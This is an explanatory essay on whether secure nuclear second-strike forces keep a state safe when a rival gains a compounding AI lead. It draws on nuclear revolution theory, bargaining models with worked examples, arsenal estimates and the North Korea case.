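# Do secure nuclear deterrents neutralize power advantages gained from AI?

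## What a secure second strike is and why compounding advantages worry rivals

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from some action, above all a nuclear attack, by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Since the early Cold War, many strategists have argued that a state able to strike back after a nuclear attack is safe from conquest, even by a far richer and better-armed enemy. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened that argument because AI might give one great power a very large advantage over the others in wealth, science and weapons.

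*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads for delivery by land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Suppose the United States holds an AI lead over China, meaning an advantage in AI capability and in the wealth, research and weapons it produces, and that the lead grows every year for a decade. Americans first have better software, then cheaper factories, and eventually weapons that Chinese engineers cannot copy. Must China's leaders fear for the survival of their state, or only for its standing in the world?

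According to the decoupling claim, a secure ability to retaliate separates a state's survival from its relative economic and technological power, so a state can fall far behind its rivals and still be safe. The claim comes from nuclear revolution theory, the view that mutual ability to retaliate makes military superiority far less useful and competition less necessary. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "secure" means and what the arsenal is supposed to protect.

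### Deterrence by retaliation

A state may decide not to attack because it expects to fail, or because it expects to suffer too much harm even if it succeeds. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described deterrence in roughly this way on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Nuclear deterrence relies heavily on the fear of that harm, since no state has a defence that can reliably stop a large missile attack.

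The threat of nuclear retaliation depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. A state that kept all its nuclear bombers on one airfield could do terrible harm by attacking first, but it could not retaliate with them if an enemy destroyed the airfield. So strategists care less about the size of an arsenal than about its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. What counts as unacceptable depends on what the attacker values and how much it wants whatever the war is about.

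Survivability is the likelihood that nuclear forces, and the means of ordering their use, outlast an attack. It is hard for attackers to overcome because even a high success rate against each launcher is likely to leave some intact. Suppose a state has 200 separate launchers and an enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, ten launchers survive, and the chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500. For even odds of destroying all 200, the enemy would need a success rate of about 99.65 percent against each. These figures depend on the chances being independent. If one discovery exposed every launcher at once, or one cyberattack disabled them all, the state would lose most of the protection that comes from having many launchers. Much of the worry about AI concerns failures of this kind.

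Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The most ambitious is a disarming first strike, often called a "splendid first strike", which leaves the victim unable to retaliate. A more modest aim is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm retaliation could do without eliminating it. An attacker can pursue these aims without destroying every weapon, and Lalwani listed two other routes: missile defences and an attack on nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders decide on nuclear use and order it. The American command and control system has more than 250 ground, space, undersea and airborne systems, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Having so many parts makes it harder to protect but also harder to disable.

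Governments still talk as if retaliation were assured, though public declarations are weak evidence of what war planners believe in private. On November 19, 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents jointly affirmed that a nuclear war has no winner and that nobody should fight one, as Çeliker (2026) reported in *ABD-Çin-Rusya zirvesi dünyadaki nükleer silah envanterini gündeme getirdi* for Turkey's Anadolu news agency.

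### What each part of a nuclear force relies on

The United States spreads its long-range nuclear weapons across submarines, missile silos and bombers, called the triad. Russia and China also have missiles on trucks, and Britain has only submarines. Each type of launcher survives for different reasons, so a technical advance that threatens one may not affect another.

A ballistic missile submarine survives by staying hidden. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and engineers design the propellers, hulls and machinery to be quiet. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that submarines can stay submerged for months and that one boat might carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to destroy even one could ruin an attacker's plan. Submarines in port are vulnerable because they are large and their location is known.

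A submarine's safety also depends on the range of its missiles. In July 2026 China fired what was probably a JL-2, its older submarine missile, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues note that a missile with that range, fired from waters near China, could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. A submarine carrying JL-2s would have to sail toward American anti-submarine forces to threaten most American cities. The Pentagon believes that China has now replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the JL-3, whose longer range lets submarines reach more American targets from waters the Chinese navy can defend.

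Mobile launchers are large trucks that each carry one missile. Crews keep them moving and hide them under netting, beneath bridges and in tunnels. A truck has little protection against a nearby nuclear blast, so its safety depends almost entirely on the enemy never knowing its location for long enough to aim and hit it. The United States has no mobile launchers because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their roads.

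By contrast, anyone with commercial satellite pictures can locate a silo, so silos must rely on concrete and steel, and on their numbers, for protection. An attacker needs a larger number of accurate warheads to destroy more silos. It may also help if the attacker cannot tell which silos contain missiles. China has built three large silo fields, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, cite a Pentagon assessment that it had loaded more than 100 missiles into them by 2025.

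A country with missile silos can also launch its missiles while the attacker's warheads are still in the air. China is developing an early-warning system that would help it do this. Kristensen and Korda judge that the system, together with the deployment of some warheads on missiles, is meant to strengthen China's second-strike capability. Launching on warning relies on sensors, and on people who have a few minutes to interpret them, instead of on silos strong enough to survive an attack.

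Bombers are vulnerable on the ground and fairly slow in the air. They survive by dispersing to more airfields or taking off on warning. Commanders can recall bombers after takeoff, but they can't recall a ballistic missile after launch. To reach their targets, bombers must get past air defences or release their own missiles from a distance.

In peacetime, China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, and only a small number, perhaps up to 34, may be on missiles or submarines at any given time. Storage lowers the risk of accidents and unauthorised use. But to use the stored warheads after a surprise attack, China would also need the storage sites, the roads between them and the missile bases, and the officers who hold the keys to survive. Kristensen and colleagues add that Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, makes it unlikely that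 he would hand warheads to the military under normal circumstances.

### The nine arsenals

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026, according to an estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has updated since 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same total in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of its yearbook. The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, while the military stockpile in the table includes only warheads in military custody and available for use.

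| State | Military stockpile | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total has fallen from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 and still falls a little each year because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. But the usable stockpile is growing again. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, though part of that increase reflects a reassessment of Russia's forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

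These are estimates, and some are uncertain. New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. For China, Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but forecasts like this have been badly wrong before. In 1984 American defence intelligence thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s. Even 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

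A larger arsenal in the table doesn't necessarily make a country safer. A few dozen warheads on a submarine that nobody can find may deter better than several hundred in bunkers at known locations. Arsenal size is also a weak indicator of wealth. Winter-Levy put the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia has the larger arsenal, much of it built on what the Soviet Union left behind.

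### Cumulative resources

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera's idea of cumulative resources, from *Causes of War*, helps explain why a growing gap frightens rivals more than a steady one. A resource is cumulative if possessing it helps its possessor protect or acquire other resources. The notion comes from Robert Dahl's work on politics inside states. Where landless workers vote by open ballot, a landlord can threaten to evict those who vote against the landlord's wishes. Land then yields political power, which the landlord uses to keep or extend the land. A secret ballot weakens this link between land and political power.

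In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of MIT lecture notes from 2018, Van Evera hypothesizes that war becomes more likely as resources become more cumulative. A resource's cumulativity is its usefulness to a state for getting or guarding other resources, minus the cost of extracting it, including the cost of policing the territory it comes from. Industry is cumulative because a state can convert it into military power, while a rebellious province might drain its owner by costing more than it contributes. When a small loss makes further losses more likely, it can affect a state's survival later, so rivals will contest things they would otherwise have let go.

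Van Evera is mostly thinking of resources that one state can seize from another, such as territory and the factories on it. An AI lead can grow at home without fighting, so it looks more like what he calls a window, a shift in relative power that may tempt the declining side to fight before its position gets worse. Compounding can make such a shift larger. Here "cumulative resources" means gains that can be used to make further gains, so that a small lead can grow.

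When two states grow at the same rate, the leader's relative advantage stays the same. For example, if one state starts 10 percent ahead and both grow at 30 percent a year, both are far stronger after ten years, but the leader is still 10 percent ahead. If being ahead raises the leader's growth to 40 percent while the follower stays at 30, the leader is about 2.3 times as capable after ten years (1.1 × (1.4/1.3)¹⁰). The case for alarm therefore depends on greater capability also bringing faster growth.

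AI is a plausible candidate for a compounding advantage because it can help make better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. These figures measure effort rather than progress. OpenAI warns that other bottlenecks, such as computing power, will probably keep research from speeding up at the same rate, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a human to step in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that AI does a growing share of the company's AI development and speeds up the work, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor unaided.

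The loop could also run through the rest of an economy. The Modern War Institute raises the possibility that very advanced AI would speed up science and raise industrial productivity enough to change the international distribution of power. Faster research could yield better sensors and missiles, automated factories could mass-produce them, and the extra wealth could pay for more computing power.

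Van Evera finds that resources are seldom highly cumulative but that governments often believe they are, with bad results. A rival that wrongly expects an AI lead to compound may behave just as dangerously as one that is right.

### Three things a deterrent might protect

A nuclear arsenal might protect several things, some much better than others, so the question "Does the deterrent still work?" is too coarse.

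At a minimum, a state expects a secure second strike to protect it from conquest or destruction. For China, this means no American government, whatever its technical advantages, could invade the mainland, overthrow the state by force or destroy Chinese cities without expecting nuclear retaliation. The threat to retaliate is most believable in these cases because the victim would have little left to lose.

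Nuclear weapons protect a state's vital interests less reliably than they prevent invasion. A state that is safe from invasion may still face coercion, meaning threats or limited force, over disputed territory, an ally, or the government's hold on power. Taiwan is the obvious example for Beijing. Winter-Levy argues that nuclear weapons limit such pressure, because contests between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who is willing to run more risk, and a state pushed on its core interests can always raise the risk. The limit is the nuclear threshold, the uncertain point at which a state would answer pressure or attack with nuclear weapons. A rival may be able to apply a great deal of pressure without reaching it. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and that both governments then took steps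 to avoid escalation. Pakistan's 170 warheads may have helped to keep the fighting short, but they did not prevent the attacks on the bases.

Nuclear weapons do little directly for a state's wider influence over markets, alliances, technical standards and other countries' affairs. Russia has the world's largest arsenal, yet it has lived for years under Western sanctions, which seem to have slowed even its nuclear modernisation. If American firms with better AI took most of China's export markets, a Chinese threat of nuclear war to win them back would not be credible.

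Yet a state's influence also affects its survival, because the money that comes with influence pays for the submarines and silos that keep the state secure. So far, this spending has been modest for a great power. Çeliker cites estimates by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons that China spent $13.5 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025 and Russia $9.5 billion, compared with $69.2 billion for the United States. At those prices, a state could fall well behind economically and still afford a force that can retaliate, unless its rival's AI lead also makes it more expensive to keep weapons hidden and under control.

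## The case that a secure arsenal protects a state that falls behind in AI

Before 1945, a state that fell far behind its rivals in wealth and technology had good reason to fear for its survival, because it could afford fewer soldiers, ships and guns, and a better-armed enemy could march on its capital. According to the decoupling claim, nuclear weapons broke this link between wealth and safety. Strategists worked out most of the argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

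The case starts from a view about why states compete for power. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1988) argued that states ultimately care most about security, and that power is a useful means that a state can have too little or too much of. A very weak state may tempt an attacker, while a very strong one may frighten others into arming and joining forces against it. No authority stands above states to keep them safe, so each has to look after itself, and the weapons that make one state safer usually make its neighbours less safe. Even peaceful governments therefore have a reason to keep up with each other. If a state could be safe without keeping up, much of that reason would disappear.

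### Punishment without victory

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the atomic bomb would force the main purpose of armed forces to change from winning wars to preventing them. He also expected numbers to matter less for atomic bombs than they had for tanks or battleships. If 2,000 bombs are enough to wreck an enemy's economy, a country with 6,000 isn't much better off than one with 2,000.

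In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that nuclear missiles let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first winning on the battlefield. Armies had destroyed cities before, but they usually had to beat the defending army first, so a government that kept winning battles could keep its own people fairly safe. With nuclear missiles, a government that is losing a war, or has already lost it, can still destroy the winner's cities.

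Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that if each side can destroy the other whatever happens on the battlefield, military superiority doesn't protect the side that has it and so shouldn't give it much influence. Wars between such states should be very rare, and the status quo should be easier to defend than to overturn. Jervis knew that governments often behaved as if superiority still mattered, but he thought this was mostly a mistake. Critics of nuclear revolution theory take the same behaviour as evidence against the theory.

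Waltz went furthest in arguing that a small arsenal is enough. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his work, quotes his view that if no state can be confident that a disarming attack would succeed, "force comparisons are irrelevant", and that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one". He thought that even weak and poor states could easily build a small force that would survive, since bombs are easy to hide and move. Trucks could carry them across a border, or small boats could attack a port. *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990) describes nuclear weapons as offering security at reasonable cost.

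Waltz came closest to the question about AI in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993). He argued that a country with less than half the economic capability of the leading producer can compete with it militarily if it is content with the status quo and relies on deterrence. He also argued that the leading country can't turn its economic superiority into military dominance over other great powers. This reasoning doesn't extend to a state that wants to conquer its neighbours, which still needs a large conventional army and would be badly hurt by falling behind.

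The argument is that a defender doesn't have to win a war, so long as it can still do terrible damage to the attacker after losing. A small number of surviving warheads can do that, and a mid-sized economy can pay for them, so a state's survival no longer depends on the size of its economy.

The step about cost is the most doubtful when applied to AI, because a rival's AI lead could keep raising the cost of keeping an arsenal survivable, and wealth would then matter again. Waltz's "easily" was too optimistic even in his own time. China is far richer than the states he had in mind, yet its submarines have only recently received the longer-range JL-3 missile.

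Waltz also expected states to keep competing. He wrote in 2000 that nuclear weapons had decisively changed how some states provide for their security, but that each state still had to rely on itself because there was no authority above them.

### When relative gains matter

In the 1980s and early 1990s, international relations scholars debated whether states care more about absolute or relative gains from cooperation, a question that bears on how a government should view a rival's AI lead. Suppose an agreement to trade AI chips would make the United States richer by 40 and China richer by 10. A Chinese government that cares about absolute gains would sign, because China gains 10. One that cares about relative gains may refuse, because China would end up 30 further behind and the United States could spend the difference on weapons. Neoliberal institutionalists, who were hopeful about cooperation,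 assumed that states focus mostly on absolute gains, while structural realists, who were less hopeful, assumed that relative gains worry states more.

Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states worry about a partner gaining more because of the constraints they face, so there is no need to assume different preferences. In his game-theoretic model, each state cares only about what it gets for itself. The two states decide how far to cooperate, and either may then use its gains to attack the other. If states lose little by fighting, each has to worry about a partner that gains more, because the partner may put the extra wealth into a successful attack. Cooperation can then collapse even though neither state cares about its relative position for its own sake. If states would lose too much by fighting for an attack to be worthwhile,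 the partner can't use its wealth this way, and a state can accept a smaller gain than its partner's without much concern.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, explains that economists reason about firms in a similar way. They assume that a firm wants profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they use the market to explain why its behavior differs between the two cases. The essay draws a related lesson from a 1994 article by Powell, which is that a state's worry about relative gains depends on its security environment and so should be explained rather than assumed.

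The essay also discusses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In the essay's version, each player loses 5 if both betray and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, that adds up to 15 or 3, so players who expect to meet again have some reason to cooperate. But this comparison assumes that both players will survive to the next round, and it no longer applies when one can eliminate the other. Secure second-strike capabilities matter because they prevent either state from eliminating the other, so both have to plan for many more rounds.

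Powell's result can also work against the decoupling claim. Suppose Chinese leaders watch an American AI lead grow for ten years without much alarm, because using force would still bring far too much damage on anyone who tried it. If American engineers then found a reliable way to track Chinese submarines, the same leaders would immediately have to worry about relative gains, even though their goals had not changed.

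### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how strongly the threat of retaliation can affect the decision to attack. Two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each holds half of it. The winner of a war takes the whole prize, and each side loses 20 in the fighting. If each state has an even chance of winning, its expected gain from war is 50 minus 20, or 30. Each state already has 50, so neither attacks.

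Then one of them builds an AI lead that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent. War is now worth 80 minus 20, or 60, to the leader, which is more than the 50 it already holds, so it gains by attacking. Powell (1996) made the general point that the probability of war depends on the disparity between the status quo and the distribution of power. Here the leader holds 50 percent of the prize but has an 80 percent chance of taking all of it, and that difference of 30 is larger than the 20 it would lose by fighting.

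If the weaker state has nuclear weapons, the attacker would lose 1,000 in a retaliatory strike, ten times the value of the whole prize. If the attacker expects retaliation with probability *q*, war is worth 60 − 1,000*q*, which is more than the 50 it gets by leaving things as they are only if *q* is below 1 percent. An attacker who expected a 2 percent chance of retaliation would value war at 40 and would do better not to start one.

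The table shows how the break-even point moves if the AI lead becomes much larger or the prize much more valuable.

| Attacker's situation | Value of war before retaliation | What the attacker already holds | War pays only if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning, war costs 20 | 60 | 50 | 1% |
| Certain victory, war costs 20 | 80 | 50 | 3% |
| Certain victory at no cost | 100 | 50 | 5% |
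| Prize of 1,000, 80% chance of winning, war costs 20 | 780 | 500 | 28% |

Even an AI lead that guaranteed victory without losses in the war itself would raise the break-even chance of retaliation only from 1 percent to 5 percent. Better drones, tanks and factories can't help the attacker much more than that, because they don't reduce the loss of 1,000 from retaliation. An advance that lowers *q*, the chance of retaliation, is far more valuable. If AI cut *q* from near certainty to one in 200, the original war would be worth 55, and the attacker would again gain from fighting it.

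The last row of the table gives less support to nuclear revolution theory. A loss of 1,000 deters well when the prize is 100, but much less well when the prize is also 1,000. Leaders who believed that the whole future depended on winning an AI race might accept risks that would seem insane in a dispute over territory.

To push *q* below 1 percent by destroying weapons alone, an attacker facing the 200 launchers in the previous section's example would need a success rate of about 99.995 percent per launcher. But the attacker may also disrupt command and control or intercept the missiles, so *q* is lower than the chance that at least one launcher survives.

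### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the two states can't make a deal. James Fearon (1995), a political scientist at Stanford, asked what stops leaders from finding a bargain they would both prefer to war. In the version without nuclear weapons, the AI leader would prefer any share above 60 to fighting. War is worth nothing to the weaker state (20 minus 20), so it would accept almost any deal and hand over at least 10, probably more. An AI lead could therefore hurt a non-nuclear state even without a war. Once the weaker state can retaliate with a probability above 1 percent, the leader's threat to attack is no longer credible and the weaker state can refuse.

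Fearon gave two reasons why rational leaders might still end up fighting. First, they know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side doesn't, and they have an incentive to bluff. Second, they may be unable to make a believable promise to stick to a bargain later. A steadily growing AI lead makes the second problem especially serious. Suppose a state can see that its rival, though not yet ahead, will be strong enough in ten years to demand nearly everything. No promise the rival makes today can prevent that. Fighting now at even odds is worth 30 to the state that will fall behind, while waiting may be worth close to nothing, leaving aside what it would enjoy in the meantime.

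A second-strike capability that the weaker state expects to keep would largely remove this motive. That state would still have its 50 in ten years, which is better than a gamble worth 30 today. So if the decoupling claim is right, the weaker state's arsenal also benefits the AI leader, because a rival that feels safe has much less reason to attack data centres or start a wider war while it still can.

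The example leaves out the cost of deterrence. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. He found a feedback loop in which arming to deter makes the status quo less attractive to a state, which makes the other side less secure. In the example, suppose each state spends 10 on its forces and a war would end the spending. Peace is then worth only 40 to the attacker, and the break-even point doubles to 2 percent. An expensive arms race can therefore make deterrence a little harder even if both arsenals remain secure.

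The realist Joseph Grieco raised a different objection in a published exchange, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. He called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignores other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. This seems fair, because a government might fear that its allies will desert it or its citizens will blame it if it falls behind, and an arsenal that prevents invasion would not stop either from happening.

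In a real crisis the risk *q* changes as events unfold, although the numbers make it look like a fixed value that the attacker knows before deciding. The model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) includes the risk that a conventional conflict escalates to a nuclear exchange without anyone intending it. Leaders know about this risk and can deliberately raise it, by putting forces on alert or refusing to back down, in the hope that the other side will give way.

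### A wrestling match and an auction

Fearon applies these ideas to AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Fearon uses the term loosely, for everything from existing models to hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, because people have predicted that all of them would bring a military revolution.

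He compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, decided by size, strength and skill. The stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He likens a conflict between states with secure nuclear forces to an auction in which the bids are risks. Each side, even one that is losing on the battlefield, can keep raising the danger of nuclear war, or even use a few weapons, until the other decides that the prize isn't worth it. The balance of interests (which side cares more) therefore becomes at least as important as the balance of conventional power.

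The earlier numbers also illustrate the auction. Suppose either side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The AI leader would gain 50 by taking the rest of the disputed prize, so it should accept a risk of up to about 5 percent. If the weaker state's government believes that yielding means its own overthrow, and values that loss at 500, it should accept a risk of up to 50 percent before giving in, so it can easily outbid the leader. Income and tank numbers matter here only if they change what each side stands to gain or lose.

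This is why Fearon argues that even if AGI brought one country enormous economic growth, that wealth alone would not enable it to take large amounts of territory by force from a nuclear-armed adversary. Coercion would also have limits, because a nuclear state can respond to any threat to something it truly cares about by raising the risk of nuclear war.

He accepts that AI could greatly change conventional war. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first armies to exploit AGI may similarly be able to seize marginal territory. Better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. He also suggests that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AI to make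 its arms industry radically more efficient. But that would involve reorganising factories, budgets and armies. People disagree about how to do this and hold information that others lack, and even brilliant weapon designs don't solve those problems.

Fearon thinks AGI would undo the nuclear revolution only if it gave its owner a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack, and he considers both unlikely. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that must all work together the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. The target would also respond to new dangers. It could add decoys, isolate its control systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or find ways to deliver warheads without missiles. It could do many of these things without AGI of its own.

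Fearon objects to arguments that allow AGI any power consistent with the laws of physics. He concedes that he has no answer if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders from afar, but says nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He asks instead what a superintelligent system would still struggle to do. For example, a general might choose between several routes of attack by flipping coins in a private room. Even an enemy with superintelligent AI couldn't predict the choice before the order went out, because it wouldn't know how the coins had landed.

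This is a good argument that an attacker can't be certain of success, but it shows less about how likely success is. An attacker that can watch every route doesn't need to predict which one the defender will randomly choose. Countermeasures also take time and money, which a state that is falling behind quickly may not have. Fearon allows that AGI could weaken some existing forces, and that the resulting race to restore them would be costly and dangerous. His confidence depends on the defender having enough time to restore them.

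If he is right, the fear that another country will get AGI first is a weak reason for an all-out race or a preventive attack. He is more worried that AI will help terrorists and small groups make biological weapons, or help all sorts of people spread distrust. A nuclear arsenal gives little protection against either threat.

### North Korea

Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, about 7 percent of the American total and about 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny beside any of theirs. He argues that in a world without nuclear weapons, such a country would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With nuclear weapons, it can deter invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this advantage doesn't help it remove Kim Jong Un's government if enough North Korean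 weapons would survive an attack. Kim also probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he would be willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war.

North Korea is a useful example for the AI debate because the gap in power is so extreme. In the previous section's calculation, ten years of faster growth left the leader about 2.3 times as capable as the follower. The American economy has been larger than North Korea's by a vastly greater factor for decades. If a small arsenal can protect Kim's government despite that gap, an AI lead would presumably have to do more than make the United States much richer than China to put China's survival in doubt.

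Still, North Korea is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had an alliance with China and, as Fearon notes, Seoul is close enough to the border for conventional weapons to devastate it. So it's hard to say how much of North Korea's present safety comes from its warheads. Fearon also rightly notes that American superiority has not given Washington any noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons, but Washington also failed to stop the programme before there were any weapons to fear.

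North Korea shows that a state can be safe without being successful. Its government has survived while the country remains poor, isolated and under sanctions. That would be a very bad outcome for a great power such as China, whose leaders want much more than to avoid invasion.

An AI lead also differs from the American advantage over North Korea, which is mostly having far more of things that have existed for decades. An AI lead might produce a new way to find or disable nuclear forces, and we can infer little about what would happen after such an invention from a large economic gap without one.

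### What deterrence would mean for an AI leader

In "The end of mutual assured destruction?", a *Foreign Affairs* article they discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy treat nuclear deterrence as a key check on what technologically powerful states can do to weaker ones. As long as deterrence holds, they argue, AI may give a country very large economic and military advantages without letting it completely dominate its nuclear-armed rivals. If AI undermined deterrence, the leading state could threaten and coerce the others as no state can today.

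Winter-Levy's point about willingness to run risks closely resembles Fearon's auction. He called it a "balance of nerves" and traced the idea to Schelling and Jervis. To show how it limits the pressure one state can put on another, he cited Russia, over which the United States has only limited leverage despite its far greater wealth and far stronger conventional forces.

The Russian example is better evidence that a nuclear arsenal limits how far other states can pressure its owner than of exactly where that limit lies. Russia also has thousands of warheads. A state with a few hundred might be just as safe from invasion, as Waltz thought, but have fewer ways to make a limited nuclear threat without using up the force it needs for its threat of last resort.

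Their argument makes the value of an AI lead depend on whether nuclear deterrence will hold. A government that believes it will hold can treat second place in AI as a serious loss it can live with. One that believes it will fail may see the race as its last chance to remain independent, and will probably take more risks to win. Winter-Levy complained that AI experts tend not to know much about nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts don't necessarily keep up with the latest AI. Lalwani's largest reservation was about a fast takeoff, in which AI improves so quickly that rivals can't adapt. She said this could really change the calculation.

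Alex Lombard argued in an honours thesis on balance-of-power theory that nuclear-armed states shift from military to economic balancing, because economic threats can also endanger a state's survival. If so, the decoupling claim should be narrower than its supporters sometimes make it. A secure arsenal protects a state from armies and missiles, but its government could still fall if its economy collapsed.

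### The conditions the claim needs

A state that is falling behind has to keep its forces survivable for as long as the gap lasts. An arsenal that would survive an attack this year may not survive one in ten years, when the rival has more and better sensors. So the state needs enough money, engineers and warning to replace whatever stops working. How fast it can do this depends on many political and organisational circumstances, as Fearon says of countermeasures in general. A government that distrusts its own officers, or ignores warnings that its submarines have become easier to find, might react too late even if it could afford the solution.

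The attacker's leaders also have to believe that the forces will survive, because deterrence depends on their estimate of *q*, which may differ a good deal from the true figure. If the real chance of retaliation were 40 percent but a president's advisers, relying on an AI system, put it at half a percent, the war in the example would seem worth fighting.

A false belief on the defender's side is also dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, the fear that a rival was about to become capable of one could lead a government to attack first. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, similarly warns that a state might feel it had to strike before it lost its deterrent. Fearon doubts that leaders would plan a first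 strike in peacetime merely because their chances had improved. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first.

Finally, the stakes must be high enough to make the threat of retaliation credible, since a state that used nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival would probably be destroyed in return. A government might use them anyway if it faced conquest, but it would be very unlikely to do so over an uninhabited island, even if all its missiles would survive a first strike.

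An attacker has less reason to take risks for a smaller prize. If the disputed prize were worth 10 instead of 100, and the losses from fighting fell from 20 to 2, war would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below one in 1,000. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter some attacks that their owner would never use them to answer. But the defender's willingness to retaliate probably falls even faster than the value of the prize, and at some point the attacker will stop believing the threat. One result is what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, in which safety from all-out nuclear war can make smaller conflicts and coercion more likely.

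## The case that relative power kept its value after mutual vulnerability

The United States and the Soviet Union went on competing for another twenty years after each became able to destroy the other. Supporters of nuclear revolution theory usually date this mutual vulnerability to the late 1960s, when Soviet nuclear forces were catching up with American ones. Both governments then built more accurate missiles, planned for long nuclear wars and courted allies much as great powers had before 1945. If a secure arsenal ensures a state's survival regardless of its relative power, their rivalry should have eased.

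Several scholars conclude that mutual vulnerability never fully separated a state's security from its relative power. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, reviewed four of their books and found that they all accept a large part of nuclear revolution theory, that major war between nuclear powers has become less likely. They reject the theory's further claim that states with secure arsenals can stop worrying about arms races, allies and each other's growth. The dispute is therefore mostly over whether a state that is safe from invasion can safely stop competing.

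In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, Walt still accepted the theory's core logic after teaching it for years, but wondered how far its effects reached. The United States could devastate any country that attacked it, yet it pays for a large navy, air force and army and regards them as essential to its security. This is evidence against the theory's wider claims about allies and influence. It is weaker evidence against the decoupling claim, because many of those forces protect places far from American shores, and Americans would probably be safe from invasion without them.

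### The price of staying secure

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that a secure arsenal is hard to get and hard to keep. Their standard is high, requiring an arsenal that "cannot be destroyed in any conceivable disarming strike" (quoted in Avey). They think that better accuracy, sensors, data processing, communications and AI are already weakening the condition in which neither side can win a nuclear war. They argue that technical change may let one side win if the political stakes are high enough, though they don't claim that a disarming first strike would be easy or attractive.

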